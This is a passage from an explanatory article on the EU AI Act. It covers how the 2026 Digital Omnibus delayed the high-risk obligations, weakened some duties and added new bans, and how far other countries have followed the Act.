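Nechita told DataFramed that, under the timetable at the time, the high-risk duties would apply two years after the Act's entry into force for the uses on its list, and after three years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the first date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and the second from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

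The reason given in the preamble is that the technical standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess products were all late. The standards were central to how Parliament's negotiators expected the law to work. Tudorache had explained in Lin's collection that a start-up of two or three people could read them and assess itself without paying a lawyer. Without the standards, small companies would have had to comply without the help meant to make compliance affordable.

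The Omnibus also weakens the claim that the Act avoided duplication. It allows the Commission to limit some high-risk duties where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it moves machinery largely under machinery legislation. It also replaces companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support this understanding. According to the preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected, though the changes were not meant to lower the level of protection.

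Other parts made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The AI Office also gained detailed powers to inspect companies and fine them over AI systems built on their own general-purpose models. This is close to the continuing supervision Nechita had called for.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, a Parliament addition that was scaled back in the trilogues, was also delayed and now applies from 2 December 2027. In November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on the form that deployers will fill in.

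Nechita does not appear to have commented publicly on the Omnibus. TPN planned a July 2025 session on simplifying regulation, and his discussion with Qualcomm, which touched on "global regulatory alignment", took place the day before Parliament's vote. These events were part of TPN's programme and do not show his own opinion.

### Influence abroad

Nechita also told DataFramed that countries around the world were copying the Act. The best example is South Korea, whose parliament passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the interview. The law took effect in January 2026. It places special duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and hiring, much as the EU does with high-risk systems. However, its fines are far lower and it has no list of banned practices.

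Other attempts failed. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and in March the governor of Virginia vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. In Lin's collection, Tudorache said that Parliament's contacts with Congress had helped prepare the October 2023 US executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Act has had some influence on companies that it does not bind. Nearly half of the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures are not legally required to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026). Citing the Act takes little effort, though, and does not prove that a company changed its products.

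Virkkunen has made a more careful claim than Nechita's. According to Stan's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (2026), she argued in September 2026 that the United States was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws. Such convergence can happen without anyone copying the EU. The US federal government still opposes international rules, but Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU supports them.
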